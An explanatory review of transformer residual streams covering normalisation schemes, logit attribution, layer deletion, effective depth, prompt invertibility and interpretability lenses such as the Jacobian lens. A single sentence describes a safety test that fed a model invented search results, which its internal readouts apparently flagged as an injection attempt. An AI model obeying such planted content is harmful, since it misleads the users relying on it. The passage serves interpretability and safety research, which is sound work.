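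Sun and colleagues propose LayerNorm Scaling, which multiplies the normalised input of layer ℓ by 1/√ℓ, so that layer 4 receives input at half its usual size and layer 64 at an eighth. In a 130-million-parameter model, this kept the variance at the last layer to about 25, compared with up to 175 without it. In a 1-billion-parameter model, it lowered perplexity (e raised to the prediction loss, so lower is better) from 17.02 to 15.71. A 7-billion-parameter model trained on 20 billion tokens, a short run for a model of that size, reached a loss of 2.50 with the scaling and 2.69 without it.

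The standard correction to the initial weights, a factor of 1/√(2L), achieves part of LayerNorm Scaling's gain over plain pre-norm. In a 250-million-parameter model, perplexity was 21.92 with plain pre-norm, 20.98 with the weight correction and 20.35 with LayerNorm Scaling. Combining the two methods was worse than using LayerNorm Scaling alone.

It is also unclear whether the method works for the reason given. If each write shrinks in proportion to its input, the hundredth write has length 0.1 and the stream before it has length about 2.3. The write then turns the stream by 2.5 degrees, compared with 5.7 degrees without scaling. Late layers therefore start out with less influence, and training has to make up the difference. *Do Depth-Grown Models Overcome the Curse of Depth?* (2025) found no improvement in the use of later layers on three measures, and concluded that the scaling concentrates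 computation in earlier layers. The lower loss may well be real, but it is weak evidence for the explanation.

### Where to put the normalisation

Normalising after the addition (post-norm), as in the original transformer, keeps the stream at a fixed length, but each rescaling shrinks the older content. If each write is perpendicular to the stream and equally long, the embedding's share falls by a factor of √2 per sublayer, reaching 1/32 after ten. Gradients also undergo repeated multiplication. *Transformers Get Stable* (2024) derives that they grow or vanish exponentially with depth under post-norm, whereas the output of a pre-norm model grows only linearly. In Sun and colleagues' experiments, post-norm nearly matched pre-norm at 130 million parameters but failed to train at 250 million.

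Llama, Qwen and Mistral models generally use pre-norm. Recent Gemma models, like Muse Glimmer, normalise both the input and the output of each sublayer, so learned scales limit the length of each write, whatever the sublayer computes. Trained models come to depend on the output normalisation. *The Residual Stream's Effective Depth* found that removing it from Gemma makes the stream collapse.

*LayerRoPE* (2026) compares these designs in models with up to 512 layers:

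| Normalisation | Update | Result as depth increases |
|---|---|---|
| Before the sublayer | x + F(norm(x)) | Stops improving after 256 layers, worse at 512 |
| After the addition | norm(x + F(x)) | Diverges from 192 layers |
| On both sides | x + norm(F(norm(x))) | Gets worse beyond 96 layers |
| Before, with LayerNorm Scaling | x + F(norm(x)/√ℓ) | Gets worse beyond 96 layers |

Choosing the best learning rate for each design separately did not fix the problem in the last three. The paper's own proposed method had the lowest loss at every depth, so an independent comparison would be useful. The differences may not matter much yet for most current models. Muse Glimmer and GLM-5, with 52 and 78 layers, are both shallower than the depth at which normalising on both sides began to hurt.

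### Splitting a logit when the divisor changes

Direct logit attribution splits a logit into contributions from each component. Researchers usually "freeze" the final normalisation's divisor, which means they record it in a normal run and treat it as a constant. The contributions then add up exactly to the logit, but they no longer measure the effect of removing a component.

The toy model from the first section shows the difference. Its embedding (1, 0), attention output (0, 1) and MLP output (1, 1) add up to (2, 2). RMSNorm multiplies this by √2 / 2.83 = 0.5 and gives (1, 1). The unembedding row for "cup" is (0.5, 1), so the logit for "cup" is 1.5. The table compares each component's frozen contribution with the drop in the logit when we subtract that component from the final stream and normalise again.

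| Component | Contribution with frozen divisor | Drop in the logit when removed |
|---|---|---|
| Embedding | 0.25 | −0.08 |
| Attention | 0.50 | 0.24 |
| MLP | 0.75 | 0 |

The MLP makes the largest contribution, but removing it doesn't change the logit, because the other two contributions add up to (1, 1), which points in the same direction as the full sum, (2, 2). Removing the embedding raises the logit slightly, because the rest of the stream points more towards "cup".

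Errors of this kind are common in real models. Baroni and colleagues compared the frozen and true direct effects of every attention head in GPT-2 Small, on 1,000 sequences of 512 tokens. The frozen version was off by 49% of the average size of the true direct effect. They then replaced the divisor with a constant, in one normalisation at a time, and fine-tuned the model to adapt, which reduced the error to exactly zero.

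Some neurons affect the logits mainly by changing the divisor in the final normalisation. Suppose a neuron adds a perpendicular vector of length 75 to a final stream of length 100, in a direction that the unembedding maps to nearly zero. The length becomes 125, and every logit shrinks to 80% of its value. The ranking of the tokens stays the same, but the probabilities become more even. Direct logit attribution would assign this neuron almost no contribution. GPT-2 Medium has such "confidence neurons" in its last MLP. When Baroni and colleagues fixed the activation of each of the top three at its average, the model's loss rose, but the same change had no effect in the version without LayerNorm, which was also overconfident.

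Removing LayerNorm from the GPT-2 models raised their loss only slightly, by 0.03 to 0.1 on filtered text. Normalisation seems to matter much more during training. Qiu, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *A Unified View of Attention and Residual Sinks*, trained 2-billion-parameter models and found that a few very large coordinates control the size of all the others through RMSNorm's shared divisor. Capping coordinates at 1,000 raised the loss by 0.006, and capping them at 100 made training diverge. Replacing RMSNorm with a function that treats each coordinate separately raised the loss by 0.259. Using learned gates to do the rescaling reduced that increase to 0.018, so the model needs some way to rescale its activations, but not necessarily RMSNorm.

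### Changing direction and changing length

If sublayers respond to direction, turning a stream vector should do more damage than rescaling it when both changes move it equally far. *Disentangling Direction and Magnitude in Transformer Representations* (Vardhan and Teja, 2026) tested this in Pythia-410M, a LayerNorm model, by either rescaling the vectors in layers 8 to 15 or turning them towards a random perpendicular direction. The vectors in those layers have a length of about 15 to 25. For a displacement of 1, turning raised the loss by 0.368 and rescaling raised it by 0.009, a ratio of about 43. For a displacement of 10, both changes badly damaged the model, and the ratio fell to 2.2.

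Grammar gave the opposite result. On pairs such as "The dogs run" and "The dogs runs", a displacement of 5 reduced accuracy from 89.5% to 69.1% when it changed the length, but only to 87.9% when it changed the direction. Vardhan and Teja suggest that length encodes a word's depth in the sentence's grammatical tree, but the correlation they found is only 0.14, so depth explains about 2% of the variation in length.

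In TinyLlama, which uses RMSNorm, small changes in length did about five times as much damage as changes in direction. This is puzzling because RMSNorm removes the length of the stream from each sublayer's input. Rescaling the stream can still do harm by changing its size relative to what later sublayers add, but the experiment does not show whether this caused the damage.

Larger RMSNorm models do not show this reversal. In *Geometric and Behavioral Stratification in Transformer Residual Streams*, Guda (2026) tested ten instruction-tuned models from families such as Llama, Qwen and Gemma. One intervention scrambled the direction of nearly the whole stream at an early layer but kept its length, and the other halved its length. Scrambling changed the next-token probabilities about 60 times as much (2.846 against 0.047 nats, a unit of difference between distributions). Scrambling also moves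 the vector about 2.8 times as far as halving does, because the scrambled vector is nearly perpendicular to the original. That probably explains some of the gap, but is unlikely to explain a factor of 60.

Ordinary changes to the text also mostly affect direction. *Latent Undertow* (2026) describes replacing a letter with a neighbouring one on the keyboard, without changing the number of tokens. The stream at the typo turned by 43 to 56 degrees on average, depending on the layer, and its length stayed about the same. For comparison, the typical angle between different prompts was 34.6 degrees.

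## What changes from the first layer to the last

Given the prompt "Beats Music is owned by", a model should predict "Apple". As in the Eiffel Tower example, attention has to bring the necessary information to the last position. Geva, Bastings and colleagues (2023), in *Dissecting Recall of Factual Associations in Auto-Regressive Language Models*, traced this process in GPT-2 XL and the 28-layer GPT-J. For each model, they used about 1,200 prompts that it completed correctly. Each prompt has a subject ("Beats Music") and a relation ("is owned by"), and the answer is an attribute of the subject ("Apple").

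### How a model recalls one fact

The early layers join the pieces of words and names. In "Beats Music", attention first has to copy information about "Beats" into the stream at "Music". In *The Remarkable Robustness of LLMs*, Lad, Gurnee and Tegmark (2024) found an attention head in an early layer of Pythia 2.8B that moves information from the earlier tokens of a four-token word to the last one.

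MLP sublayers then add attributes of the subject to the stream at the subject's last token. To measure this, Geva and colleagues multiplied the stream vector at that token by the unembedding matrix and calculated what share of the 50 highest-scoring tokens, leaving out common words, occur in Wikipedia paragraphs about the subject. For "Iron Man", the high-scoring tokens included "Marvel", "Stark" and "armor". The share rose with depth to nearly 50%, compared with about 4% for the average of the subject's token embeddings in GPT-2 XL. Setting the MLP outputs at this position to zero in ten consecutive early layers cut the share by about 88%, while zeroing the attention outputs cut it by less than 30%.

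Information about the relation reaches the last position before information about the subject. Geva and colleagues showed this by stopping the last position from attending to chosen tokens in a window of neighbouring layers. Blocking attention to the relation lowered the probability of the correct answer by 35–45%. Blocking attention to the subject lowered it by up to 60%, and the largest drops came from blocking later layers. The order was the same whether the subject or the relation came first in the text.

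Attention often carries the answer itself from the subject to the last position. For 68.2% of the prompts, at least one attention sublayer in GPT-2 XL wrote to the last position a vector whose highest-scoring token was the model's final answer. The answer ranked only about 1,000th on average in the subject's own vector, so the heads select it from many other attributes. Some heads also seem to store facts. In 30.2% of these cases, a head's OV matrix alone mapped one of the subject's tokens to the answer. For about a third of the prompts, no attention sublayer wrote the answer this way, so the trace describes a common route but not the only one.

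Later work supports the role of early MLPs in GPT-type models, but *Do All Autoregressive Transformers Remember Facts the Same Way?* (2025) reports that in Qwen-type models, attention contributes more to factual recall than the MLPs do. The trace also covers only the first token of each answer. In *How Do LLMs Use Their Depth?* (2025), Gupta, Yeung and colleagues studied answers of up to three tokens, such as "New York City", and found that the first token takes the most layers to emerge. Once "New" is in the text, "York" and "City" become readable at much earlier layers.

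### Deleting and swapping layers

Models cope surprisingly well when researchers delete a layer or swap two, even though the trace suggests that layers must run in a fixed order. Lad and colleagues deleted single layers, or swapped neighbouring ones, in four GPT-2 and four Pythia models without retraining them. The altered models kept 72–95% of their original prediction accuracy, except when the change was near either end of the network. Deleting or moving the first layer ruined every model's predictions, and swapping the last two layers did the same in Pythia but not in GPT-2. In the middle of the network, swapping two layers did less harm than deleting one. *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens* (2023) had earlier reported a similar result, finding only the first layer crucial.

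Skip connections add each layer's output to a running sum, so deleting a layer removes its term and alters what later layers compute from it, but the other terms still reach the end. The first layer is different because everything after it depends on its output. In Pythia, the first MLP runs in parallel with attention and takes only the current token as input, so Lad and colleagues regard it as an extension of the embedding.

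Next-token accuracy understates how much the middle layers matter. If an altered model picks the original token 95% of the time, and the disagreements are independent, it reproduces a 100-token answer only 0.6% of the time. Not every changed token is a mistake, but a few mistakes can ruin a long calculation. *Demystifying the Roles of LLM Layers in Retrieval, Knowledge, and Reasoning* (2025) reports tests on several tasks with layers removed. Shallow layers mattered most for retrieval and for the probabilities a model gives to text, while reasoning and generating answers depended on the middle and deep layers. Csordás and colleagues also cite an experiment in which removing half the layers hardly affected a multiple-choice test of general knowledge but did affect mathematics.

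### Four stages or three phases

Lad and colleagues used these results and several other measurements to propose four stages:

| Stage | What the layers do | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Detokenisation | Join nearby tokens into words and names | Attention focuses more on the previous five tokens than it does later |
| Feature engineering | Build up properties of the text | Classifiers trained on the stream improve, but the next-token prediction hardly does |
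| Prediction ensembling | Turn these properties into candidate tokens | Neurons that promote particular tokens become common, peaking at about 85% of the depth |
| Residual sharpening | Remove leftover features and adjust confidence | Neurons that suppress particular tokens outnumber those that promote them |

"Ensembling" here means that the model combines the contributions of many neurons to predict the next token. In one test, classifiers that used several of these neurons predicted whether the next token would end in "-ing" better than classifiers that used one. Lad and colleagues warn that the stages describe averages over many tokens and that they overlap. In the factual prompt, for example, the subject's vector can still be gaining attributes while the last position is already receiving information about the relation.

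Lombardo, Trimigno and Cagnoni (2026), in *A Geometric Perspective on Next-Token Prediction in Large Language Models*, divide the depth differently. For each layer of eight Qwen2.5 and OLMo 2 models, they trained a lens, which here is a matrix that corrects the stream vector so that the unembedding gives the model's final prediction. They then found the directions on which each matrix acts most strongly and compared the subspaces of neighbouring layers. The similarity rises in the early layers, stays nearly level and falls near the end. The two bends in this curve mark the boundaries between the phases:

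| Phase | Average share of layers | Layers gained per extra layer of depth (Qwen2.5 / OLMo 2) | Final token ranked first without a trained lens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seeding Multiplexing | 20% | 0.11 / 0.26 | about 1% |
| Hoisting Overriding | 59% | 0.89 / 0.62 | 3–10% |
| Focal Convergence | 21% | 0.00 / 0.11 | 30–50% |

In the first phase, the layers write many candidate tokens into the stream, and the stream spreads over more directions. In the second phase, one candidate gradually overtakes the others while the number of directions stays about the same. In the third phase, the updates become up to ten times longer and concentrate on fewer directions, which turns the vector towards the unembedding row of the chosen token.

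The evidence for exactly three phases is weaker than the table suggests. The method locates one bend in each half of the curve, so it would divide any smooth hump into three parts, and Lombardo and colleagues did not test the phases by intervening in the models. Their most useful result may be that, in the middle phase, the trained lens ranks the final token first at up to 56% of positions, compared with 3–10% for the unembedding alone. The jump that Lad and colleagues saw about halfway through, using only the unembedding, may therefore partly reflect when the information takes a form the unembedding can read, rather than when it first appears.

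### Closing in on the final vector

One can also follow the stream without translating it into words, by comparing each intermediate vector with the final one. Mudarisov, Burtsev and State (2026), in *The Geometry of Inference in Transformer Residual Streams*, did this for six models with 1.5 to 8 billion parameters. They ran 1,024 text passages of 256 tokens through each model and recorded the stream at the last position after every layer. For each intermediate vector, they counted how many of the other 1,023 passages had final vectors closer to it than its own passage's final vector was.

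From the first layer on, a passage's vector was closer to its own final vector than to other passages' final vectors on average. But many individual final vectors from other passages were closer still. By Euclidean distance, hundreds remained closer through much of the network in five of the six models. By cosine similarity, the number of closer vectors generally fell earlier. In the middle layers of Mistral-7B and Llama-3-8B, this cosine-based count fell while the Euclidean distance to the passage's own final vector hardly changed.

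This is possible because Euclidean distance also depends on length. If s is the length of the current vector divided by that of the final one, and c is the cosine similarity between them, then

(distance / final length)² = s² + 1 − 2sc

With s = 0.2 and c = 0.1, the result is 0.04 + 1 − 0.04 = 1. With s = 0.8 and c = 0.4, it is 0.64 + 1 − 0.64 = 1. The second vector is longer and its direction is much better, but it is no closer.

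A small improvement in direction can also eliminate many rivals. If 1,023 rivals pointed in random directions in a space of 4,096 dimensions, their cosine similarities with the current vector would mostly lie within about 0.016 of zero. If the current vector's similarity to its own final vector rose from 0.016 to 0.047, the number of closer rivals would fall from about 162 to one or two. Real final vectors are not spread evenly, and Mudarisov and colleagues predicted the counts better with distributions that have preferred directions.

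New rivals entered the set of closer rivals as others left, especially in Qwen2.5-1.5B, even at depths where the total was falling. This rules out a straight path to the final vector. Let x be the current vector, u the direction of its own final vector, and v the direction of a rival. The rival is closer in direction when x · (u − v) is negative. Along a straight path, this number changes at a constant rate and ends at zero or above, so a rival that isn't closer at one depth can't become closer later.

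Early vectors are closer to their own final vectors than to most rivals partly because of the input token. When Mudarisov and colleagues compared only passages ending in the same token, 36% of the rivals were closer than the passage's own final vector after the first layer of Qwen2.5-1.5B, compared with 6% for passages ending in other tokens. Most same-token rivals were still farther away, so the context probably contributes as well. The number of closer rivals must reach zero at the last layer, where the vector is its own final vector, so the informative results are the layer at which it first reaches zero and whether it rises again.

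### Does each layer refine a guess?

Many researchers describe a forward pass as iterative refinement, in which the stream holds a draft of the prediction and each layer improves it. Gupta and colleagues found some support for this view using trained lenses on four models. In the first layer of Pythia-6.9B, the top prediction was one of the ten most common tokens more than 75% of the time, compared with about a third in the last layer. Later layers changed about 80% of these early predictions. Predictions of function words and punctuation settled in earlier layers than predictions of nouns and verbs.

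It is unclear whether the early predictions are guesses in any useful sense. A lens trained to match the final output will favour common tokens when it can extract little information from the vector, because that is the best prediction without context. The later layers may not use these predictions.

Another experiment by Gupta and colleagues supports this concern. They took the vector at the answer position from a sentiment question, whose answer is "positive" or "negative", and inserted it at the same layer while the model was answering a multiple-choice question. When they inserted it after an early layer, the model still answered with one of the letters A to D. When they inserted it after a later layer, the model answered "positive" or "negative". Later layers can't have merely refined the early vector, since the model replaced it with information from other positions. Together with the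 return of rivals and the factual recall trace, this suggests that refinement describes the later layers much better than the early ones.

### Do models use their depth efficiently?

If later layers mostly adjust a prediction, making a model deeper may help little. Csordás and colleagues tested this mainly in Llama 3.1 70B, using ten school mathematics problems for most experiments. They skipped one layer at a time and measured how much the output of every later layer changed. Skipping a layer in the first half of the model changed many later computations, while skipping one in the second half had little effect on other layers but still changed the current prediction. Layers in the second half therefore seem to contribute to the prediction largely independently of one another.

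Layers in the second half had almost no effect on the predictions at later positions. The architecture partly explains this, because a late layer's output can reach other positions only through the attention layers above it. But the shrinking number of remaining layers does not explain why the effect dropped sharply around the middle.

Csordás and colleagues looked for signs that harder problems use more layers. A model that solves a problem in steps within one pass must compute later steps in later layers, because each step needs the result of the one before. They tested mathematics problems of varying difficulty and factual questions that required varying numbers of steps, with 20 examples at each level. The influence of the later layers did not increase with difficulty or the number of steps. They also trained linear maps from each layer of Qwen 2.5 1.5B to each layer of the 14B version.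 Layers at the same relative depth matched best, which suggests that the larger model spreads similar computations over more layers.

Hu and colleagues extended these tests to Qwen2.5 models of several sizes. They defined effective depth as the point where the layers stop opposing the stream's existing content and begin to reinforce it. On a test of everyday reasoning, this point was between 58% and 69% of the way through the base models and did not clearly depend on model size. The figures were similar for versions trained to write long chains of reasoning, and for competition mathematics. The reasoning versions probably improve by writing down intermediate results, which then pass through all the layers again as text.

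The share of wasted layers is very uncertain. Hu and colleagues also measured effective depth by how soon the intermediate predictions resemble the final one. For Qwen2.5-32B on the same everyday-reasoning test, their three measures gave effective depths of 69%, 95% and 97% of the layers, leaving 3% to 31% for refinement. They acknowledge that the measures are unstable.

The phases Lombardo and colleagues describe also fit poorly with uniform stretching. If a Qwen model were stretched uniformly from 28 to 48 layers, every phase would grow by 71%, but they estimate that about 18 of the 20 extra layers go to the middle phase. The linear maps may be too coarse to show the difference. Still, both results suggest that deeper models mostly do more of the same kind of work.

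Gupta and colleagues found that easy tokens settle earlier. This is compatible with a fixed use of depth, because an answer can become readable early even if every later layer runs and still adjusts its probability.

Transformers can, however, learn to vary the depth they use. When Csordás and colleagues trained small models from scratch on mathematics, all of them used more layers for later steps. The effect was larger in a design that reuses the same layers, particularly when the model was trained to predict only the answer, not the question. Fine-tuning a Llama model mostly failed to produce the same change. Ordinary pretraining may therefore at least partly explain how large models use their layers.

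### What survives of the input

Even at the last layer, the stream still distinguishes the prompt from nearly every other. Nikolaou, Mencattini and colleagues (2025), in *Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible*, proved that different prompts almost surely give different final vectors at the last position. "Almost surely" means with probability 1 over the random initial weights. The proof has four steps:

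1. Take two different prompts and consider the squared distance between their final vectors as a function of the model's weights. If the activation functions are smooth enough, as GELU and Swish are but ReLU is not, this function is real-analytic, which means that a power series describes it around every point.
2. A real-analytic function is either zero everywhere or zero only on a set with no volume, like a curve drawn on a sheet of paper.
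3. The distance is not zero everywhere. For example, one can choose weights that make a head attend to the first token where the prompts differ and copy it to the last position.
4. Random initial weights therefore miss the set of collisions with probability 1. Gradient descent cannot squeeze a region with volume into a set without any, so this remains true after any finite number of training steps.

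Nikolaou and colleagues also compared the vectors of 100,000 prompts, about 5 billion pairs, and found no collisions. They counted two vectors as colliding if the distance between them was below 0.000001. The smallest distance in Llama-3.1-8B was 0.001 after the first layer and 0.62 after the last. In a harder test, they took the ten prompts with the closest vectors and appended every token in the vocabulary to each. This gave more than 343 billion pairs per model, again with no collisions.

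Nikolaou and colleagues then recovered the text itself, using an algorithm that requires the stream vectors at all positions in one layer. It finds the first token by running candidates through the model until one produces the observed vector, then keeps that token and moves on to the next position. It recovered all 100 test prompts of 20 tokens from GPT-2 Small without an error, in an average of 28 seconds each. Anyone who stores or transmits these vectors is in effect storing or transmitting the user's text. Recovering a prompt from the last position's vector alone is possible in principle, but they gave no efficient method for doing so.

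The proof assumes exact vectors, but computers round them. Muse Glimmer's vectors have 6,656 numbers, so at 16 bits per number there are at most 2^106,496 possible vectors. Its vocabulary of 202,048 tokens allows more prompts of 6,100 tokens than that, so some of those prompts must share a final vector. Such collisions could still be extremely hard to find.

A prompt can be recoverable even if the model doesn't use all of it. The theorem holds even for an untrained model with random weights. The recovery algorithm runs the whole model on one candidate after another, so it can exploit a tiny difference in any direction. But a neuron or head reads only a few fixed directions, and a tiny difference in those directions usually changes its output very little.

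Csordás and colleagues tested how far into the network a model keeps using the information in its stream. In Llama 3.1 8B, they replaced the vector at one token with an average vector, which removes the information specific to that token. On an arithmetic problem, this changed the answer's probabilities considerably in the first half of the network but had little effect in the second half, even though the original vectors there would still have been enough to recover the prompt.

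## Turning intermediate vectors into words

A stream vector in the middle of a model may contain enough information to recover the prompt, but that doesn't tell us what the model has worked out so far. To find out, researchers use lenses, which turn an intermediate vector into a score for every token in the vocabulary. The highest-scoring tokens then serve as a rough description of the vector. The three best-known lenses share one formula:

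lens(h_l) = softmax(W_U norm(A_l h_l + b_l))

Here h_l is the stream vector after layer l, and norm and W_U are the model's own final normalisation and unembedding. The matrix A_l and the vector b_l replace the remaining layers. The lenses differ in how A_l and b_l are chosen.

### Three choices of matrix

The logit lens, which the blogger nostalgebraist introduced in 2020, sets A_l to the identity matrix and b_l to zero, so it skips the remaining layers and unembeds the vector unchanged. Geva and colleagues did essentially the same when they found "Marvel" and "armor" in the vector for "Iron Man". The logit lens relies on a direction having the same meaning in every layer. Skip connections make this partly true, but later layers can read a concept from one direction and write it to another. The logit lens then shows unrelated tokens.

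*Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens* allows for such changes by training a separate A_l and b_l for each layer. Training adjusts them so that the lens's probabilities match the model's final probabilities as closely as possible. This encourages the lens to use any information in the vector that helps predict the output, whether or not the later layers use it.

In July 2026 researchers at Anthropic introduced the Jacobian lens, or J-lens. Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, set b_l to zero and A_l to an average derivative:

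J_l = E[∂h_final,t′ / ∂h_l,t]

The matrix inside the brackets is a Jacobian. Each entry gives the change in one coordinate of the final vector at position t′ per unit of a very small change in one coordinate of the vector at position t. E is the average over positions t, all positions t′ from t onwards, and 1,000 prompts of 128 tokens. Including later positions helps catch concepts that appear in the model's output only later. Averaging over many prompts reduces effects specific to one context.

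A toy model shows how the three lenses can give three different answers. Suppose the prompt asks for the colour of the fourth planet from the Sun. The stream has width 3, and the coordinates of the final vector are the logits for "Mars", "red" and "tin". Halfway through the model, coordinate 3 stands for Mars, and the vector at the last position is (0, 0, 1). An MLP then moves the 1 to coordinate 1, and an attention head copies (0, 3, 0) from an earlier position. The final vector is (1, 3, 0), so the model outputs "red". Suppose also that the MLP and attention steps always happen together in the text used to train the tuned lens.

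| Lens | What A_l does to (0, 0, 1) | Result | Top token |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logit | Leaves it unchanged | (0, 0, 1) | tin |
| Tuned | Maps it to the final vector that usually follows | (1, 3, 0) | red |
| Jacobian | Maps it to its own effect on the final vector | (1, 0, 0) | Mars |

The Jacobian lens gives "Mars" because raising coordinate 3 by 0.1 raises the final "Mars" logit by 0.1 and doesn't change what the head copies.

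Gurnee and colleagues saw the same differences in Claude Sonnet 4.5, on a question whose answer was "red" and whose unstated intermediate step was "Mars". The J-lens showed "color", then "Mars", then "red" as depth increased. The logit lens also showed "Mars" and "red", but in the first 58% of the layers it gave fragments such as "vah". The tuned lens ranked "red" first from 38% of the depth onwards, so it showed the answer in place of the intermediate step.

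Neel Nanda's *A Review of Anthropic's Global Workspace Paper* (2026), which Anthropic commissioned, offers an explanation. A regression measures what usually follows when a concept is present, so it includes the results of later computation. A derivative measures the effect of a tiny increase in the concept, which is too small to set off much further computation. However, by Stein's lemma, the average derivative of a function equals its regression slope if the inputs are normally distributed and nothing else affects the output. Gurnee and colleagues point out that neither condition holds for the stream. In the toy model, the second condition fails because "red" comes from another position.

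The tuned lens has another weakness in early layers. In roughly the first third of Sonnet 4.5's layers, its trained matrix was nearly the identity, and its advantage over the logit lens came only from the bias b_l. Since b_l is the same for every input, that advantage doesn't come from information in the vector.

None of the three lenses is best for every purpose. The tuned lens predicted the model's next token best at every depth, and the J-lens did worst through most of the network. But when Gurnee and colleagues looked for known intermediate concepts in six kinds of prompt, the J-lens found the most in all six, although its lead over the logit lens was modest in two. On questions like the one about Mars, removing the intermediate concept's J-lens direction from the stream also changed the output about twice as much as removing its logit-lens or tuned-lens direction. Nanda notes that most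 of the improvement in finding these concepts comes from including later positions. Versions of the J-lens that use only one position did only slightly better than the logit lens.

### The J-space

The J-lens gives each token its own vector at every layer. If u_t is the unembedding row of token t, then u_t · (J_l h) = (J_lᵀ u_t) · h, so the token's score before normalisation is the dot product of h with a fixed vector, v_t = J_lᵀ u_t. *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis in Jacobian-Space* (2026) shows that v_t is also the direction in which a small change to h raises the token's score fastest, averaged over contexts.

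A model usually has many more tokens in its vocabulary than dimensions in its stream, so combinations of J-lens vectors can produce practically any stream vector. Gurnee and colleagues get a smaller set by limiting how many can be combined. They define the J-space of a layer as every sum of k J-lens vectors, each multiplied by a number that is zero or positive. They usually set k to 25 or less, because about 25 of these vectors are typically active at once.

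For example, take a stream of width 2 with the J-lens vectors (1, 0), (0, 1) and (−1, −1). The J-space is the whole plane when k = 2, but only three rays from the origin when k = 1. In the k = 1 case, the nearest point to (3, 1) on these rays is (3, 0), so that is its J-space component, and the remainder is (0, 1).

In Sonnet 4.5, the J-space component accounted for at most 10 percentage points more of the variance of the stream vectors than the same number of random directions did. The J-lens output was mostly noise in the first third of the layers and predicted the next token in the last few. In the layers between, it often included concepts that appeared in neither the prompt nor the output. Given "calc: ( 4 + 17 ) * 2 + 7 =", Claude Opus 4.5 answered 49, and the J-lens ranked 21 highest, then 42, then 49 in successively deeper layers. In a safety test, an auditor gave the same model invented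 search results about Anthropic, which the model ignored in its reply. While it was processing these results, the top J-lens tokens included "fake", "injection" and "fraud", which suggests that the model had recognised an attempt to manipulate it.

### Swapping concepts

A concept can show up in a lens without affecting the output. To test whether the model uses the concepts in its J-space, Gurnee and colleagues exchanged one for another. They put the J-lens vectors of a source token and a target token side by side in a matrix V and changed h to

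h + V(σ(c) − c), where c = V⁺h

Here V⁺, the pseudoinverse of V, finds the two numbers c that best reproduce h as a weighted sum of the two vectors, and σ swaps these numbers. The part of h perpendicular to both vectors stays the same. For example, if the two vectors are (1, 0, 0) and (0, 1, 0), the stream vector (5, 1, 7) becomes (1, 5, 7).

In one experiment, Sonnet 4.5 was told to think of an item in a category, such as a sport, and then name it. The model answered "Soccer", but when "Soccer" and "Rugby" were swapped in its intermediate vectors at every position, it answered "Rugby". Across 14 categories, such swaps moved the swapped-in word into the model's five most likely outputs in 88% of trials.

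The researchers next compared the J-space with the rest of the stream. For each concept, they recorded the stream just before the model answered "Tell me about" that concept, and subtracted the average over 100 other concepts. They split the resulting concept vector into its J-space component, typically 6–7% of its variance, and the remainder. They also repeated the experiment with questions that have an unstated intermediate step. For example, completing "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is" requires identifying the animal as a spider. Here they built each concept vector from several prompts that imply the same intermediate, and counted a swap as successful only if the answer matching the new concept ranked first.

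| What they swapped | Naming an item | Two-step questions |
|---|---|---|
| J-lens vectors | 88% | 60% |
| J-space component of the concept vector | 59% | 61% |
| Remainder | 5% | 28% |
| Remainder, with the J-space clamped | 0% | 6% |

The last row is a control. Swapping only the remainder could still work indirectly if later layers detect the new concept there and write it into the J-space. Gurnee and colleagues blocked this route by clamping the concept's J-lens coordinates to their values from a normal run. Swapping the remainder then had almost no effect.

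The 88% result in the naming experiment is weaker evidence than it appears. A J-lens vector is by definition a direction that makes its token more likely, so adding the vector for "Rugby" should make the model more likely to output "Rugby". Clamping that direction in every layer should likewise make "Rugby" harder for the model to output, whatever route the information takes. In the experiment that produced the 59% and 5% figures, both changes were rescaled to the same length, although the J-space component is normally about a quarter as long as the remainder. The comparison therefore shows that a change in the J-space has more effect than an equally long change outside it, but it doesn't show that the J-space component accounts for most of the effect at its usual size.

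The two-step questions avoid the first problem because the swapped concept is not the answer. When "ant" replaced "spider", the model's answer changed from 8 to 6. The vector for "spider" might already contain a little of "8", so Gurnee and colleagues swapped either the intermediate or the answer in different ranges of layers. Swapping the intermediate took effect earlier, by a median of about 17% of the model's depth, which suggests that the model uses the intermediate before it has computed the answer. Nanda finds this persuasive, but on some prompts in Qwen 3.6 27B, an open-weight model, the two swaps were about equally effective.

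If many parts of a model read the same J-lens vector, one swap should change the answers to many different questions. Replacing the "France" vector with the "China" vector changed the model's answers about the country's capital, language and continent. Across 16 kinds of question about countries, months, animals and numbers, such swaps succeeded on 76 of 192 trials, and on 101 when their strength was doubled. They worked best for countries and poorly for number words. The model may not use the J-space for small numbers, or it may represent them in directions that don't match the J-lens vectors.

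Other tasks don't seem to depend on the J-space. In eight passages, Gurnee and colleagues swapped the name of the passage's language in the J-space, for instance "Spanish" for "French". Sonnet 4.5 then said that a Spanish passage was in French, and named Victor Hugo when asked for a famous author in the passage's language. But it still wrote fluent Spanish when told to continue the passage. Removing the ten most active J-lens vectors at each position, over a wide range of layers, reduced accuracy on two-step questions almost to zero but barely affected accuracy on multiple-choice knowledge tests and sentiment classification.

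The part of a vector outside the J-space still has considerable effects, even though the model can't easily report what it contains. In a comment on Llama-70B, Viswanath describes adding this part of a concept vector. The model denied that a concept had been inserted, but the addition still had causal effects.

### Concepts longer than one token

The J-lens has one vector per token, so it has no single vector for a concept whose name the tokeniser splits into pieces. "Blackmail" appears only as "black", and "photosynthesis" as "phot". A concept with no short name may be spread over many tokens or not appear at all. Some readouts make no sense even in the middle layers, and Gurnee and colleagues don't know whether these are noise or concepts of this kind.

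One proposed partial solution is a template lens. For each of about 12,700 common words, Claude wrote passages that stop just before the word would appear. The template for a word is the average stream vector at the end of its passages, minus the average for the other words, with a correction for directions in which all stream vectors vary a lot. Templates found concepts of up to four tokens about as well as single-token ones, while the J-lens did much worse as length increased. Replacing the template for Tchaikovsky with the one for Beethoven changed the model's answer for the nationality of the composer of *Swan Lake* from "Russian" to "German".

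Like the tuned lens, however, the template lens relies on correlation and sometimes shows the final answer too early. It is also less reliable in the last layer. On one set of transcripts, the word the model was about to produce was among the template lens's top ten words only 67% of the time.

### Tests on other models

The main experiments used Anthropic's own Claude models, whose weights are not public, so tests on open models matter. The most negative result comes from a self-described beginner who fitted a J-lens to the small and medium versions of GPT-2. On 60 prompts, the logit lens ranked the model's own next token higher than the J-lens did in all 11 layers tested in the small model and in 22 of 23 in the medium one. The logit lens was also better at predicting tokens up to five places ahead. That result is harder to dismiss because the J-lens takes later positions into account.

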